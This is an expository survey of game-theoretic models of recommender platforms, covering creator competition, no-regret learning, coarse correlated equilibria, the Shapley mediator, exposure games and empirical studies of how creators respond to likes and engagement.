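# Recommender platforms as a game between platform, creators and users when creators learn and preferences drift

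## The three parties and the tools for analysing their game

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items from a large stock of videos, songs, articles or products to show each person. On services such as YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, much of that stock comes from independent creators, who earn more when the system sends them a bigger or happier audience. The system's recommendations therefore affect what creators make later. Researchers in computer science and economics treat this as a game, meaning that several parties each make a choice and each party's result depends on everyone's choices.

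The game has three parties. The platform runs the recommender system, chooses what each user sees and sets how creators earn money. A creator chooses what content to make. A user chooses what to click, watch, rate or skip among the items on offer. Zhu, Karimireddy and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning in a Creator Economy*, break one round of play into four steps:

1. The platform announces a contract, which is a rule for what a creator will earn from a piece of content.
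2. Each creator makes one item.
3. The platform looks at the items and decides which of them each user will see.
4. Users respond, for instance with ratings or tips. The platform records a reward for every item a user saw, learns nothing about the items it held back, and pays the creators under the contract.

Then the next round starts, and the platform can use everything it has recorded so far. Its aim is to keep as much as possible after paying creators:

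$$u(f,\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \big(R_k-f(c_k,R_k)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the contract, $\pi$ the recommendation rule, $c_k$ the item from creator $k$, and $R_k$ the total reward it earns. Creators want to maximise their income minus the cost of making their content. Users want to see content they like, and in the simplest models they react honestly to each item. A strategic user might instead skip a video she enjoyed to stop the system from recommending ten more like it.

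The parties know very different amounts. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) describes a creator whose item does badly. It may be that nobody wants that kind of item, that this one is poor, or that too many rivals offer the same thing. Each cause calls for a different response. The creator usually can't tell which one applies, but the platform often can, because it sees the whole audience and all the rival items.

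They also give a small example of why the platform can't simply send every user to the closest match. Of eight users, five are closer to the first of two creators and three are closer to the second. A creator who draws fewer than four users in a period leaves. Matching by closeness therefore drives out the second creator and leaves three users with content they don't much like. If the platform instead moves one nearly indifferent user from the first creator to the second, each has four users and both stay. That user gets a slightly worse match, and the first creator loses one user.

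Zhu and colleagues held users' tastes fixed and made each creator's content a mechanical function of the contract. They left open the game in which creators have to learn users' tastes from their own earnings, and those tastes change while the creators are still learning.

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) treats each party as a system with an internal state and an output. A viewer's state is her preferences, and her output is clicks. A creator's state is a decision about what to make, and the output is an upload. The recommender's state is its current estimate of everyone's tastes, and its output is recommendations, which affect the other two parties' states. Dean and colleagues found that researchers had mostly modelled viewers and creators separately, with different mathematics for each. Work on creators has kept growing. For example, *Learning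 Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) extends it to publishers who compete for attribution in AI question-answering systems.

### Embeddings and relevance

Analysing the game mathematically requires a measure of how well an item suits a user. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or an item as a point in a shared space, where closeness stands for relevance. The embedding of user $j$ is $x_j$, and the embedding of the item that creator $i$ makes is $s_i$. A relevance score $\sigma(s_i,x_j)$ measures how well the two match, usually from 0 (no interest) to 1 (a perfect match). A common choice is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, if a sports fan and sports videos are at (1, 0), and a travel fan and travel videos are at (0, 1), the dot product is 1 when a video matches the fan's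 interest and 0 when it doesn't.

Under top-K recommendation, the platform scores every item for a user and shows the K highest-scoring items, breaking ties at random. A creator's choice of content is modelled as a choice of position in the embedding space. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) still uses this set-up, with creators moving their content from one embedding to another while the platform works from noisy estimates of what users like.

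Two measures of a creator's success recur. Exposure is how many users a creator reaches. Engagement also counts how much those users value the content. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, write engagement as

$$u_i(s)=\sum_j \Pr[j \text{ picks } s_i]\cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{value to } j \mid j \text{ picks } s_i]$$

where $s$ is the full list of creators' choices and the value is the relevance score plus a random term for things like the user's mood. Dropping the second factor leaves exposure.

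### Sports or travel

Yao and colleagues motivate their work with a population of many sports fans and a few travel enthusiasts. In a simplified version that can be solved by hand, two creators, A and B, each choose sports or travel. The platform shows each user one item. A share $x$ of users like only sports and the rest like only travel. A creator's payoff is the share of all users it satisfies, and if both creators choose the same topic, they split those users equally. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

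| | B posts sports | B posts travel |
|---|---|---|
| **A posts sports** | $x/2,\ x/2$ | $x,\ 1-x$ |
| **A posts travel** | $1-x,\ x$ | $(1-x)/2,\ (1-x)/2$ |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. In symbols, for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i'$,

$$u_i(s_i',s_{-i})\le u_i(s_i,s_{-i})$$

where $s_{-i}$ means everybody else's choices. Suppose both creators post sports. Each earns $x/2$, and one who moved to travel would earn $1-x$. Staying put is best exactly when $x/2\ge 1-x$, which rearranges to $x\ge 2/3$.

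When $x=0.70$, each creator earns 0.35 from sports and would earn 0.30 by switching to travel, so neither has a reason to switch. Welfare, the share of users who get something they like, is 0.70 because the 30% who like travel get nothing. It would be 1.00 if one creator covered travel.

For $x$ strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, the creators cover one topic each in every equilibrium where neither randomises, and welfare is 1.00. A shift in tastes that moves $x$ from 0.65 to 0.70 is therefore enough to make the travel content disappear. If the platform instead paid for exposure, whether or not users were satisfied, two sports creators would earn 0.50 each, and both covering sports would be an equilibrium from $x=1/2$ upwards.

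### Regret, and a learner that keeps it small

All of that assumed creators who know $x$. A creator who doesn't know it has to post something, look at the earnings and adjust. The usual test of whether someone does this sensibly is external regret, which is how much more a player would have earned with the best single fixed action in hindsight, holding everything else as it happened:

$$R_i(T)=\max_{s_i'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(s_i',s_{-i}^t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(s_i^t,s_{-i}^t)$$

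Here $T$ is the number of rounds and $s^t$ is what the creators posted in round $t$. If creators randomise, the payoffs are expected payoffs. If A posts travel for 100 rounds at $x=0.70$ while B posts sports, A earns 30 in total. Posting sports throughout would have earned it 35, so A's regret is 5.

Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, motivate the idea with a client who buys a sophisticated algorithm and later complains that a simple rule would have done better. Low external regret protects the seller only against comparisons with rules that always choose the same action. Dynamic regret measures the shortfall against a rule whose action changes from round to round. The external regret formula also assumes that B would have stayed on sports if A had chosen differently. B might have reacted, and policy regret accounts for such reactions.

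A learning method is no-regret if $R_i(T)/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. The name is slightly misleading, because total regret can keep rising as long as it rises more slowly than the number of rounds.

The standard example is Hedge, which comes from Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*. It works with losses between 0 and 1, so for a creator in the example the loss can be 1 minus the payoff. In the form that *Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets* (2020) gives, it runs as follows:

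1. Give every action $a$ a weight $w_1(a)=1$.
2. In round $t$, pick an action at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Find out the loss $\ell_t(a)$ of every action, including those not picked.
4. Set $w_{t+1}(a)=w_t(a)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(a)}$ and go back to step 2.

The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets how fast the learner reacts. Actions that have done badly become less likely, but their probability never reaches zero. The learner must randomise because an opponent can assign a loss of 1 to whichever action a predictable learner is about to choose, and 0 to the rest. Such a learner loses $T$ in total, while the best of $N$ fixed actions loses at most $T/N$.

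Blum and Mansour show why the method works, using a version that multiplies weights by $(1-\eta)^{\ell}$, which is the same rule with the step size on a different scale. Take losses of 0 or 1. In each round the total weight shrinks by a fraction $\eta$ times the learner's expected loss. Since the total starts at $N$, it ends at no more than $Ne^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the learner's total expected loss. But the total can't fall below the weight of the single best action, which is $(1-\eta)^{L_{\min}}$ if that action lost $L_{\min}$. A learner who loses a lot must therefore be facing actions that all lost a lot. Taking logarithms, for $\eta\le 1/2$,

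$$L\le(1+\eta)L_{\min}+\frac{\ln N}{\eta}$$

and with $\eta=\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$ the regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$. For two actions and 10,000 rounds that is about 167, or less than 0.017 per round. No method can improve on the growth rate in general: if a fair coin decides in each round which of two actions loses, every learner's expected regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt T$.

In the sports and travel game at $x=0.70$, sports beats travel by 0.05 if the rival posts sports and by 0.55 if the rival posts travel. With $\eta=0.1$, the weight on sports after 1,000 rounds is at least $e^5\approx 148$ times the weight on travel, whatever the rival has posted, so the creator then posts travel less than 1% of the time.

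### What a creator actually gets to see

Step 3 of Hedge needs full feedback, meaning the payoff of every action. But creators get only bandit feedback, meaning the payoff of what they posted. A creator who posted a sports video doesn't find out what a travel video would have earned that day. Blum and Mansour compare this to a commuter who learns the travel time only for the road she drove.

The usual fix is to run Hedge on estimated losses. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes that Hedge serves as a subroutine in bandit algorithms, of which Exp3 is the best known. Exp3 divides the one loss it observes by the probability with which it picked that action, and sets the estimates for all other actions to zero. If an action had a 10% chance of being picked, its loss is therefore multiplied by ten when it is picked. An estimate can be far off in any single round, but the estimates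 are correct on average.

Exp3 has to explore more than Hedge. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) gives Exp3 a regret bound of order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$, against $\sqrt{T\log N}$ for Hedge, which is worse by a factor of $\sqrt N$. The difference hardly matters for two topics, but a creator choosing among 500 kinds of video faces a bound about 22 times larger than under Hedge and needs roughly 500 times as many rounds to get the same guarantee per round.

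### Where no-regret creators end up

If every creator learns this way, their average behaviour approaches a looser kind of equilibrium than Nash's. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a joint distribution of play $\alpha$ from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\alpha}[u_i(s_i',s_{-i})]\le\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\alpha}[u_i(s)]\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } s_i'$$

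*Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Barakat, 2025) explains a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) using a trusted referee, who draws one action for each player from a joint distribution $\alpha$ and privately tells each player their own action. Before hearing this advice, each player must either commit to following it or choose a fixed action instead. In a CCE, if the others follow their advice, a player's expected payoff from following is at least as high as from any fixed action.

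When $x=0.50$, the referee can toss a coin to decide which creator covers sports and which covers travel. Each creator earns 0.50 by following the assignment. A creator who always posted sports would cover the same topic as the other creator half the time and average 0.375, so the coin toss is a CCE. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently, whereas the coin toss always gives the two creators different topics. But every Nash equilibrium is a CCE.

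The link to learning, which Barakat traces to Hannan in 1957, takes one line to prove. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the average play, obtained by choosing one of the $T$ rounds at random and repeating what the creators did in it. For any fixed action $s_i'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\bar\alpha}[u_i(s_i',s_{-i})-u_i(s)]=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(s_i',s_{-i}^t)-u_i(s^t)\big]\le\frac{R_i(T)}{T}$$

The left side is what player $i$ would gain by committing to $s_i'$, and the right side is average regret. If every player's average regret goes to zero, so does the gain from any such commitment, which is the definition of a CCE. Monnot and Piliouras establish a strong equivalence between no-regret play and CCEs, so the set of CCEs fairly describes what no-regret learners can do.

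The result concerns only average play, so creators may cycle forever and still satisfy it. It also doesn't identify which CCE they approach, and the set of CCEs can be uncomfortably large. Barakat points to games in which a CCE consists entirely of actions that are strictly worse than some alternative whatever the others do. That can't happen with two actions. At $x=0.70$, every round a creator spends on travel adds at least 0.05 to its regret against "always sports", so a creator with total regret $R$ spends at most $20R$ rounds on travel in expectation. Both creators therefore drift into sports, and the only CCE is the bad equilibrium.

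It is more reasonable to assume that creators reach a CCE, the looser notion, than a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is hard to compute in general, whereas a CCE exists in every finite game and simple learning rules lead towards it. Yao and colleagues add that in recommenders where content can vary continuously, a Nash equilibrium may not exist, because a tiny change in an item can push it on or off a user's top-K list and make payoffs jump.

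### The price of anarchy

The last tool puts a number on how much users lose. The price of anarchy is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium:

$$\text{PoA}=\frac{\max_s W(s)}{\min_{\alpha\in\text{CCE}}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\alpha}[W(s)]}$$

where $W$ is total user welfare. A value of 1 means competition costs nothing. In the sports and travel game at $x=0.70$ it is $1.00/0.70\approx 1.43$.

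The price of anarchy depends on which equilibria are counted. At $x=0.50$, the creators are in equilibrium when they choose different topics. Welfare is then 1.00, and counting only these equilibria gives a price of anarchy of 1. The creators are also in equilibrium when each chooses a topic by an independent coin toss. Half the time they pick the same topic and serve only half the users, so average welfare is 0.75. This is the worst CCE, so the price of anarchy over all CCE is 1.33. Using CCE is the cautious choice because any upper bound on the loss then also holds for Nash equilibria.

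*Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2008) drops the assumption that players reach a Nash equilibrium and assumes only that each keeps regret low. The price of total anarchy compares the best possible welfare with the average welfare over the whole run of play. On a recommender platform, that includes the rounds in which creators are still learning what their audience wants.

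## 2017 to 2022: creators who already know what users want

Economists modelled competition by position long before recommender systems existed. In 1929 Harold Hotelling imagined two shops on a straight street, with customers living evenly along it. Goods and prices are identical, so everyone walks to the nearer shop, and each owner decides only where to put the shop. Suppose the shops start a quarter of the way in from either end, so each serves half the customers. If the left-hand owner moves to the centre, that shop serves everyone up to the 5/8 point. The other owner then has the same reason to move in, and both shops end up side by side at the centre. Each still serves half the customers, but the average walk has doubled from 1/8 of the street's length to 1/4.

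If the street stands for a range of tastes and the shops for videos, this model describes a crude recommender platform. With three shops, no arrangement is stable, because the outer two move inward and take the middle shop's customers until its owner moves to the outside. *Shapley Facility Location Games* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2017) changed one assumption: customers choose among shops with certain probabilities instead of always walking to the nearest. This version always has a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no shop owner randomises.

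### The Shapley mediator

A year later, the same two researchers put a recommender system between creators and users in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018). Each of $N$ creators chooses from a finite list of items. User $i$ has a satisfaction level $\sigma_i$ between 0 and 1 for every item. The platform's recommendation rule, called the mediator, shows each user one of the published items or nothing. Creators earn one unit per display, so they care only about exposure.

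In their example, creator 1 can publish item a or item b, and creator 2 has only item c:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** (creator 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **b** (creator 1) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **c** (creator 2) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the platform always shows the best item, a wins users 2 and 3 against c, while b wins only user 3. Creator 1 therefore publishes a, and the users' total satisfaction is 2.0 instead of the 2.6 it would have been with b.

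Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz wanted a recommendation rule that is both fair to creators and stable. Fairness here means that an item never goes to a user who gets nothing from it, equally satisfying items have equal chances of being shown, one user's recommendations don't depend on which other users are present, and a user's favourite item has a better chance than the rest. Stability means that every game under the rule has a pure Nash equilibrium. They proved that no rule can satisfy all these conditions and always show an item.

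The proof uses a game that works like rock-paper-scissors. Two creators can each publish any of three items, which satisfy three users at levels (0, 1, 0.5), (0.5, 0, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0). If they publish different items, each creator is sure of one user, because the rival's item gives that user no satisfaction. The third user likes both items but prefers one, so fairness gives the preferred item a better than even chance. The second item beats the first in this way, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. The creator who is behind can always switch to the item that beats the rival's.

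The way out is to show nothing some of the time. For each user, the Shapley mediator works as follows:

1. Draw a number $Y$ at random between 0 and 1.
2. If $Y$ is higher than the user's satisfaction with every published item, show nothing.
3. Otherwise, choose with equal chances among the items whose satisfaction level is at least $Y$.

Take user 3 when the creators have published b (0.9) and c (0.1). A draw below 0.1 leaves both items in the running, a draw between 0.1 and 0.9 leaves only b, and a higher draw means no recommendation. Item b therefore appears with probability $0.05+0.80=0.85$. In general, sort the user's satisfaction levels from lowest to highest as $\sigma^1\le\dots\le\sigma^N$, with $\sigma^0=0$. The item in place $\rho$ then appears with probability

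$$\sum_{m=1}^{\rho}\frac{\sigma^m-\sigma^{m-1}}{N-m+1}$$

This is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in a team. Each creator's credit is the improvement their item makes to the user's best option when items are added one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. Item b adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes after c, so its average is again 0.85.

Across the three users, creator 1 now expects 1.6 displays from b and 0.7 from a, so it publishes b. The users' total satisfaction is 2.145, up from 2.0 when the platform always showed the best item, even though they now sometimes see nothing.

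The rule is stable because the game has an exact potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a creator's payoff whenever that creator switches items. The function comes from cutting each user's satisfaction scale into thin slices. An item at level 0.9 covers every slice up to 0.9, and the creators who cover a slice share its width equally. A slice of width $w$ covered by $k$ creators adds $w(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k)$ to the potential, which is the sum over all slices and users. If one of those creators leaves the slice, the creator's payoff and the potential both fall by $w/k$. Any set of choices that maximises the potential is a pure Nash equilibrium, and because each profitable switch raises the potential, creators who keep making such switches eventually stop. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz proved that no other fair and stable rule makes the total chance of a display equal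 the user's satisfaction with the best available item.

### How badly users can fare

The outcome is reasonably good for creators. The best possible total number of displays is at most $(2N-1)/N$ times the total in the worst pure equilibrium, and this factor is always below 2. Users' losses have no such limit. Suppose one creator has one item, which satisfies one user at level $\varepsilon$. The Shapley mediator shows the item with probability $\varepsilon$, so the user's expected satisfaction is $\varepsilon^2$, whereas always showing it would give $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the user gets a hundredth of what was available. This loss comes entirely from withholding a poor item when the alternative is worth nothing. Competition does not contribute to it, because the creator has no choice to make.

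When the platform always shows each user the best item, total satisfaction can also fall below the best possible by an unlimited factor, because of the creators' incentives. Suppose creator 1 can publish either item A, which satisfies the first of two users at 1 and the second at 0, or item B, which satisfies both at 0.02. Creator 2 has only an item that satisfies both at 0.01. Item A would be shown only to the first user and item B to both, so creator 1 publishes B. Total satisfaction is then 0.04, but it would have been 1.01 with A. Under the Shapley mediator, A earns 0.995 expected displays and B earns 0.03, so creator 1 publishes A.

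How much users can lose under a mediator depends on the value they get from seeing nothing. If the items are adverts that interrupt an app, a user may be happiest without one. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz set the value of no display at 1 for this case and proved that users under the Shapley mediator then lose at most a factor of 4. They calculated numerically that the factor is about 1.76. If the platform always shows the best item, users' loss is still unbounded. *From Recommendation Systems to Facility Location Games* (2018) responds to these losses by calling for mediators that balance the welfare of users and creators, preferably without intervening too much.

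### Exposure games

A finite list of items fits a catalogue better than it fits modern recommender systems, which place content anywhere in an embedding space. Two groups dropped the list independently in 2022. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, define an exposure game. Each of $n$ creators picks an embedding $s_i$ of length 1, and a user with embedding $c$ sees creator $i$'s item with probability

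$$p_i(c)=\frac{e^{\langle c,s_i\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\langle c,s_j\rangle/\tau}}$$

where $\langle c,s_i\rangle$ is the dot product. A creator's payoff is the average of $p_i(c)$ over all users. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much randomness the platform adds, for instance to explore what users like. At $\tau=0$ everyone sees only their best match. Without the fixed length, creators could win simply by making their vectors longer.

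With two creators, two dimensions, no negative numbers and $\tau=0$, the game reduces to Hotelling's street, which here runs from pure sports to pure travel. Both creators settle on the median user's taste. Adding a third topic can remove this pure equilibrium. Suppose equal groups of users want sports, travel and cooking. A video that blends all three equally scores about 0.58 with everyone. A rival who posts an equal mix of sports and travel scores about 0.71 with two groups and takes two-thirds of the audience. The first creator can then win two groups by posting mostly sports with some cooking. Whatever one creator posts, the other can get two-thirds of the audience, and they can't both have two-thirds at once, so no pure equilibrium exists. There is always an equilibrium in which creators randomise.

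A little randomness in the platform's recommendations can remove a pure equilibrium. Suppose two-thirds of users want sports and one-third want travel. With no randomness ($\tau=0$), two creators who both post pure sports are in equilibrium. At a slightly higher temperature $\tau$, one of them can turn a little towards travel and gain travel fans while losing almost no sports fans. Hron and colleagues proved that the only possible pure equilibrium is then for both to post content that matches the average taste. But at low temperatures, a creator who moves slightly from there towards sports wins nearly all the sports fans, so no pure equilibrium exists.

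At high temperatures, creators are in an approximate equilibrium when they all post content that matches the average taste, because none can gain more than a tiny amount by posting something else. Exploration makes serving a niche less worthwhile, since the platform sends much of the niche's audience elsewhere. This is awkward for platforms, because exploration is supposed to help niche content. Hron and colleagues saw the same pattern when they placed 10 or 100 simulated creators among user embeddings from MovieLens, a set of film ratings, and LastFM, a record of music listening. By a temperature of $\tau=1$, the creators had bunched together. The simulations moved each creator in small steps, so they found points where no creator gains from a small change. These may not be full equilibria, since a creator might still gain from a larger change.

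Platforms may also have a reason to show people something other than their best match. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) again models creators who work for exposure. In this model, the best algorithm for an advertising-funded platform recommends some content that viewers would be better off without, because the attention encourages creators to produce.

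### When creators specialise

The other 2022 model puts a price on length where Hron and colleagues had fixed it. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, treat the direction of a content vector $p$ as its genre and its length $\|p\|$ as its quality. Every user sees their best match, and a creator's profit is

$$(\text{number of users won})-\|p\|^{\beta},\qquad \beta\ge 1$$

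This game has no pure equilibrium. If two creators tie for a user, one of them can win that user outright with a tiny improvement, and if nobody ties, a winner can save money by making slightly worse content. Creators must therefore randomise, and Jagadeesan and colleagues study equilibria in which they all draw their content from the same distribution. Creators specialise if that distribution contains more than one genre.

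Whether they do depends on how hard it is to please different users with one item. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of all score lists $(\langle u_1,p\rangle,\dots,\langle u_N,p\rangle)$ that items of length at most 1 can achieve with the $N$ users. Raise every score to the power $\beta$ to get $\mathcal S^\beta$, and add all weighted averages of its members to get $\bar{\mathcal S}^\beta$. An equilibrium with a single genre exists exactly when

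$$\max_{y\in\mathcal S^\beta}\prod_i y_i=\max_{y\in\bar{\mathcal S}^\beta}\prod_i y_i$$

Otherwise every equilibrium of this kind has several genres. The number of creators doesn't enter into it.

Two users, one at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), make the condition easy to check. Using ordinary Euclidean length, the best compromise points halfway between them and scores $1/\sqrt2$ with each, which gives a product of $2^{-\beta}$. Averaging the two specialised items gives (1/2, 1/2) and a product of 1/4. The average wins when $\beta>2$. Cost explains why: an item that scores 1 with both users has length $\sqrt2$ and costs $2^{\beta/2}$, while an item that scores 1 with only one of them costs 1. Above $\beta=2$, pleasing both costs more than twice as much as pleasing one. For two equally large groups whose tastes lie at an angle $\theta$, the threshold is

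$$\beta^*=\frac{2}{1-\cos\theta}$$

so it rises from 2 at 90° to 4 at 60°. The closer the tastes, the more steeply costs must rise before anyone specialises.

With two creators competing for the users at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and $\beta\ge2$, one equilibrium has a neat form. Both creators always choose the same quality, $r=(2/\beta)^{1/\beta}$, and draw a random angle between the two tastes with density $2\cos\theta\sin\theta$. Against such a rival, an item with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, neither above $r$, beats the rival for the first user with probability $z_1^2/r^2$ and for the second with probability $z_2^2/r^2$. The expected number of users won is therefore $\|p\|^2/r^2$, which depends on quality alone, so no genre is better than another. Profit is highest at quality $r$, where the creator wins one user on average and pays $2/\beta$. That leaves

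$$1-\frac{2}{\beta}$$

or 0.5 at $\beta=4$. In a single-genre equilibrium profit is always zero, because creators compete on quality until the cost uses up everything they earn. Specialised creators meet less competition and can keep some of it. Whether users gain from the variety or lose from the weaker pressure on quality is a question Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open.

Exposure is still the only thing these creators earn from. Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, let them earn from engagement instead. Creators divide a fixed budget of effort among the features of the embedding space. In any equilibrium, each item puts the whole budget into one feature. The reason is that a better match pays twice, through more displays and more value per display, so a mixture earns less than the best of its ingredients.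 (When the platform chooses by the same formula as in exposure games, the proof needs enough rivals.)

If each user cares about only one feature and the platform shows items in proportion to how well they match, creators spread out roughly in line with the audience. With $m_f$ users and $n_f$ creators on feature $f$, the equilibrium condition is

$$\frac{n_f}{m_f}\le\frac{n_{f'}+1}{m_{f'}}\quad\text{for all } f,f'$$

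With two creators and 70% of users being sports fans, $2/0.70\approx2.86$ is less than $1/0.30\approx3.33$, so both creators post sports, as in the sports and travel game. With three creators on sports, the left side would be $3/0.70\approx4.29$, which is more than 3.33, so one of them would move to travel. Travel fans get no travel posts here only because there are too few creators.

Acharya and colleagues also tested temperature on MovieLens embeddings with 100 creators. At $\tau=100$, all the creators chose the same feature. They began to separate at around 10 and specialised most at 0.01, the lowest setting tried. The effect of temperature that Hron and colleagues found therefore still holds when creators are rewarded for engagement, but the content they converge on is the single most popular feature instead of a blend of all tastes.

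### Known payoffs, passive users, fixed tastes

Creators in all these models know what any item would earn against any given rivals. To choose b over a, creator 1 has to compare 1.6 displays with 0.7, and calculating those numbers requires knowing every user's satisfaction level and the platform's rule. Hron and colleagues defend this assumption for YouTube, where popular creators have detailed audience statistics and strong reasons to experiment. They consider full control over an item's embedding less realistic, because a creator can change a video without knowing how its position in the platform's embedding space will change.

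In these models, users never skip a good video to influence later recommendations, and watching a thousand sports videos does not change their tastes. Because only the creators' choices change, an equilibrium can describe where the platform ends up, but not whether creators would get there or how long they would take. One extension Jagadeesan and colleagues hope to see is a model in which creators learn their best responses through repeated interaction with the platform.

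## From 2019: creators who adjust by trial and error, and whether they settle

Real creators see the likes, views and comments on what they have already posted, but not how other content would have performed. Whether they could find an equilibrium depends on how they respond to that feedback.

### Do creators learn from feedback?

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, compared people who post for likes with animals that press a lever for food. In their model, posting in quick succession takes effort but waiting means missing likes, so people should post again sooner when their posts have been earning more likes on average. The researchers fitted the model to 1,046,857 posts by 4,168 users of Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. It explained the timing of posts better than a fixed habit did for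 about 70% of the Instagram users. When their average reward was high, these users waited about 18% less between posts, or roughly eight hours.

To test whether likes affect how soon people post again, Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes and changed how many likes posts received halfway through. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when each post earned 0–9 likes than when it earned 10–19. *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* applied a similar model to Instagram and found a higher learning rate in adolescents than in adults.

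More attention has larger effects. Srinivasan (2023), in *Paying Attention*, used two billion posts from Reddit, a discussion site where most users are anonymous and unpaid. After a post went viral, its author posted 183% more per day for the next month, compared with 190% more on TikTok. In an experiment, Srinivasan had bots add AI-written comments to randomly chosen Reddit posts. Three comments led authors to post 15% more over the next week, but six had no effect on average, partly because Reddit users disliked more of those comments or suspected a bot. Authors responded strongly to the first 20 upvotes but only modestly to the next 200. Munger, in *On Social Media, Demand Slopes Upwards*, doubts that such numbers will last, because a "post" isn't a stable unit in the way a dollar is.

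The closest match to the models is an experiment that changed how tweets were ranked. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analyses this experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users, in which Twitter raised the relevance scores of some users' tweets for two weeks. One extra like, retweet or reply led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on the site over the following two weeks, and the most responsive 1% to spend over two minutes more. Users also wrote more tweets. The experiment can't show what would happen if Twitter boosted everyone, because the ranking would then stay the same.

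These studies measure how much people post, whereas creators in the models choose what to post. The best evidence on content comes from *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, who used a trained classifier to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When the likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled, that user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The estimate controls for how much the user tweeted and for feedback on other tweets. Users with longer histories on Twitter responded less to recent feedback. Users also adopted the tone of those around them, and in politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, the likes they received influenced them less.

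Creators do respond to rewards, but these studies don't show that they have no regret. A creator who posts travel videos, gets some likes and then posts more travel videos fits Lindström and colleagues' findings. But if 70% of users want sports and the only rival posts sports, that creator's regret against "always sports" grows by 0.05 every round. None of the studies measured what people would have earned by posting something else. Experienced users respond less to rewards, which may mean that they have found what works or that they have stopped looking.

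No-regret learning is easier to defend as an assumption about professionals. In *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2024) consider publishers who hire consultants to raise their search rankings. The publishers judge a consultant by how much better, in hindsight, they could have done, which is what regret measures.

### One profitable change at a time

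Better-response dynamics are a simpler model of adjustment. One creator at a time switches to content with a strictly higher payoff, given what the others are posting now. The new content needn't be the best option, and the creators can move in any order. They stop when nobody can gain by switching, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. The model assumes that a creator can tell in advance that a switch will raise their payoff, whereas a no-regret learner can find out by trying.

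Suppose 70% of users want sports, 30% want travel, and both creators start with travel. The first switch raises one creator's payoff from 0.15 to 0.70. The second raises the other's from 0.30 to 0.35, and then they stop:

| Creators post | Payoffs | Potential | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| travel, travel | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| sports, travel | 0.70, 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| sports, sports | 0.35, 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.70 |

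As with the Shapley mediator, whenever a creator switches, the potential changes by exactly as much as that creator's payoff. Here a topic with audience $D$ and $k$ creators contributes $D(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k)$ to the potential. Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that better-response dynamics always stop in a potential game if creators switch only for gains above some fixed amount, however small. This minimum rules out an endless series of ever smaller improvements.

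The second switch lowers welfare from 1.00 to 0.70. A potential guarantees that creators settle, but they may settle somewhere bad for users.

### Settling without a potential

Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, proved convergence in a game with no exact potential. Each creator chooses one topic to write about, and the quality of their writing on each topic is fixed, so an economist may write well about economics and badly about sport. The platform shows everyone interested in a topic the best item on it and breaks ties at random. Creators earn either from exposure or from clicks, which are exposure multiplied by quality.

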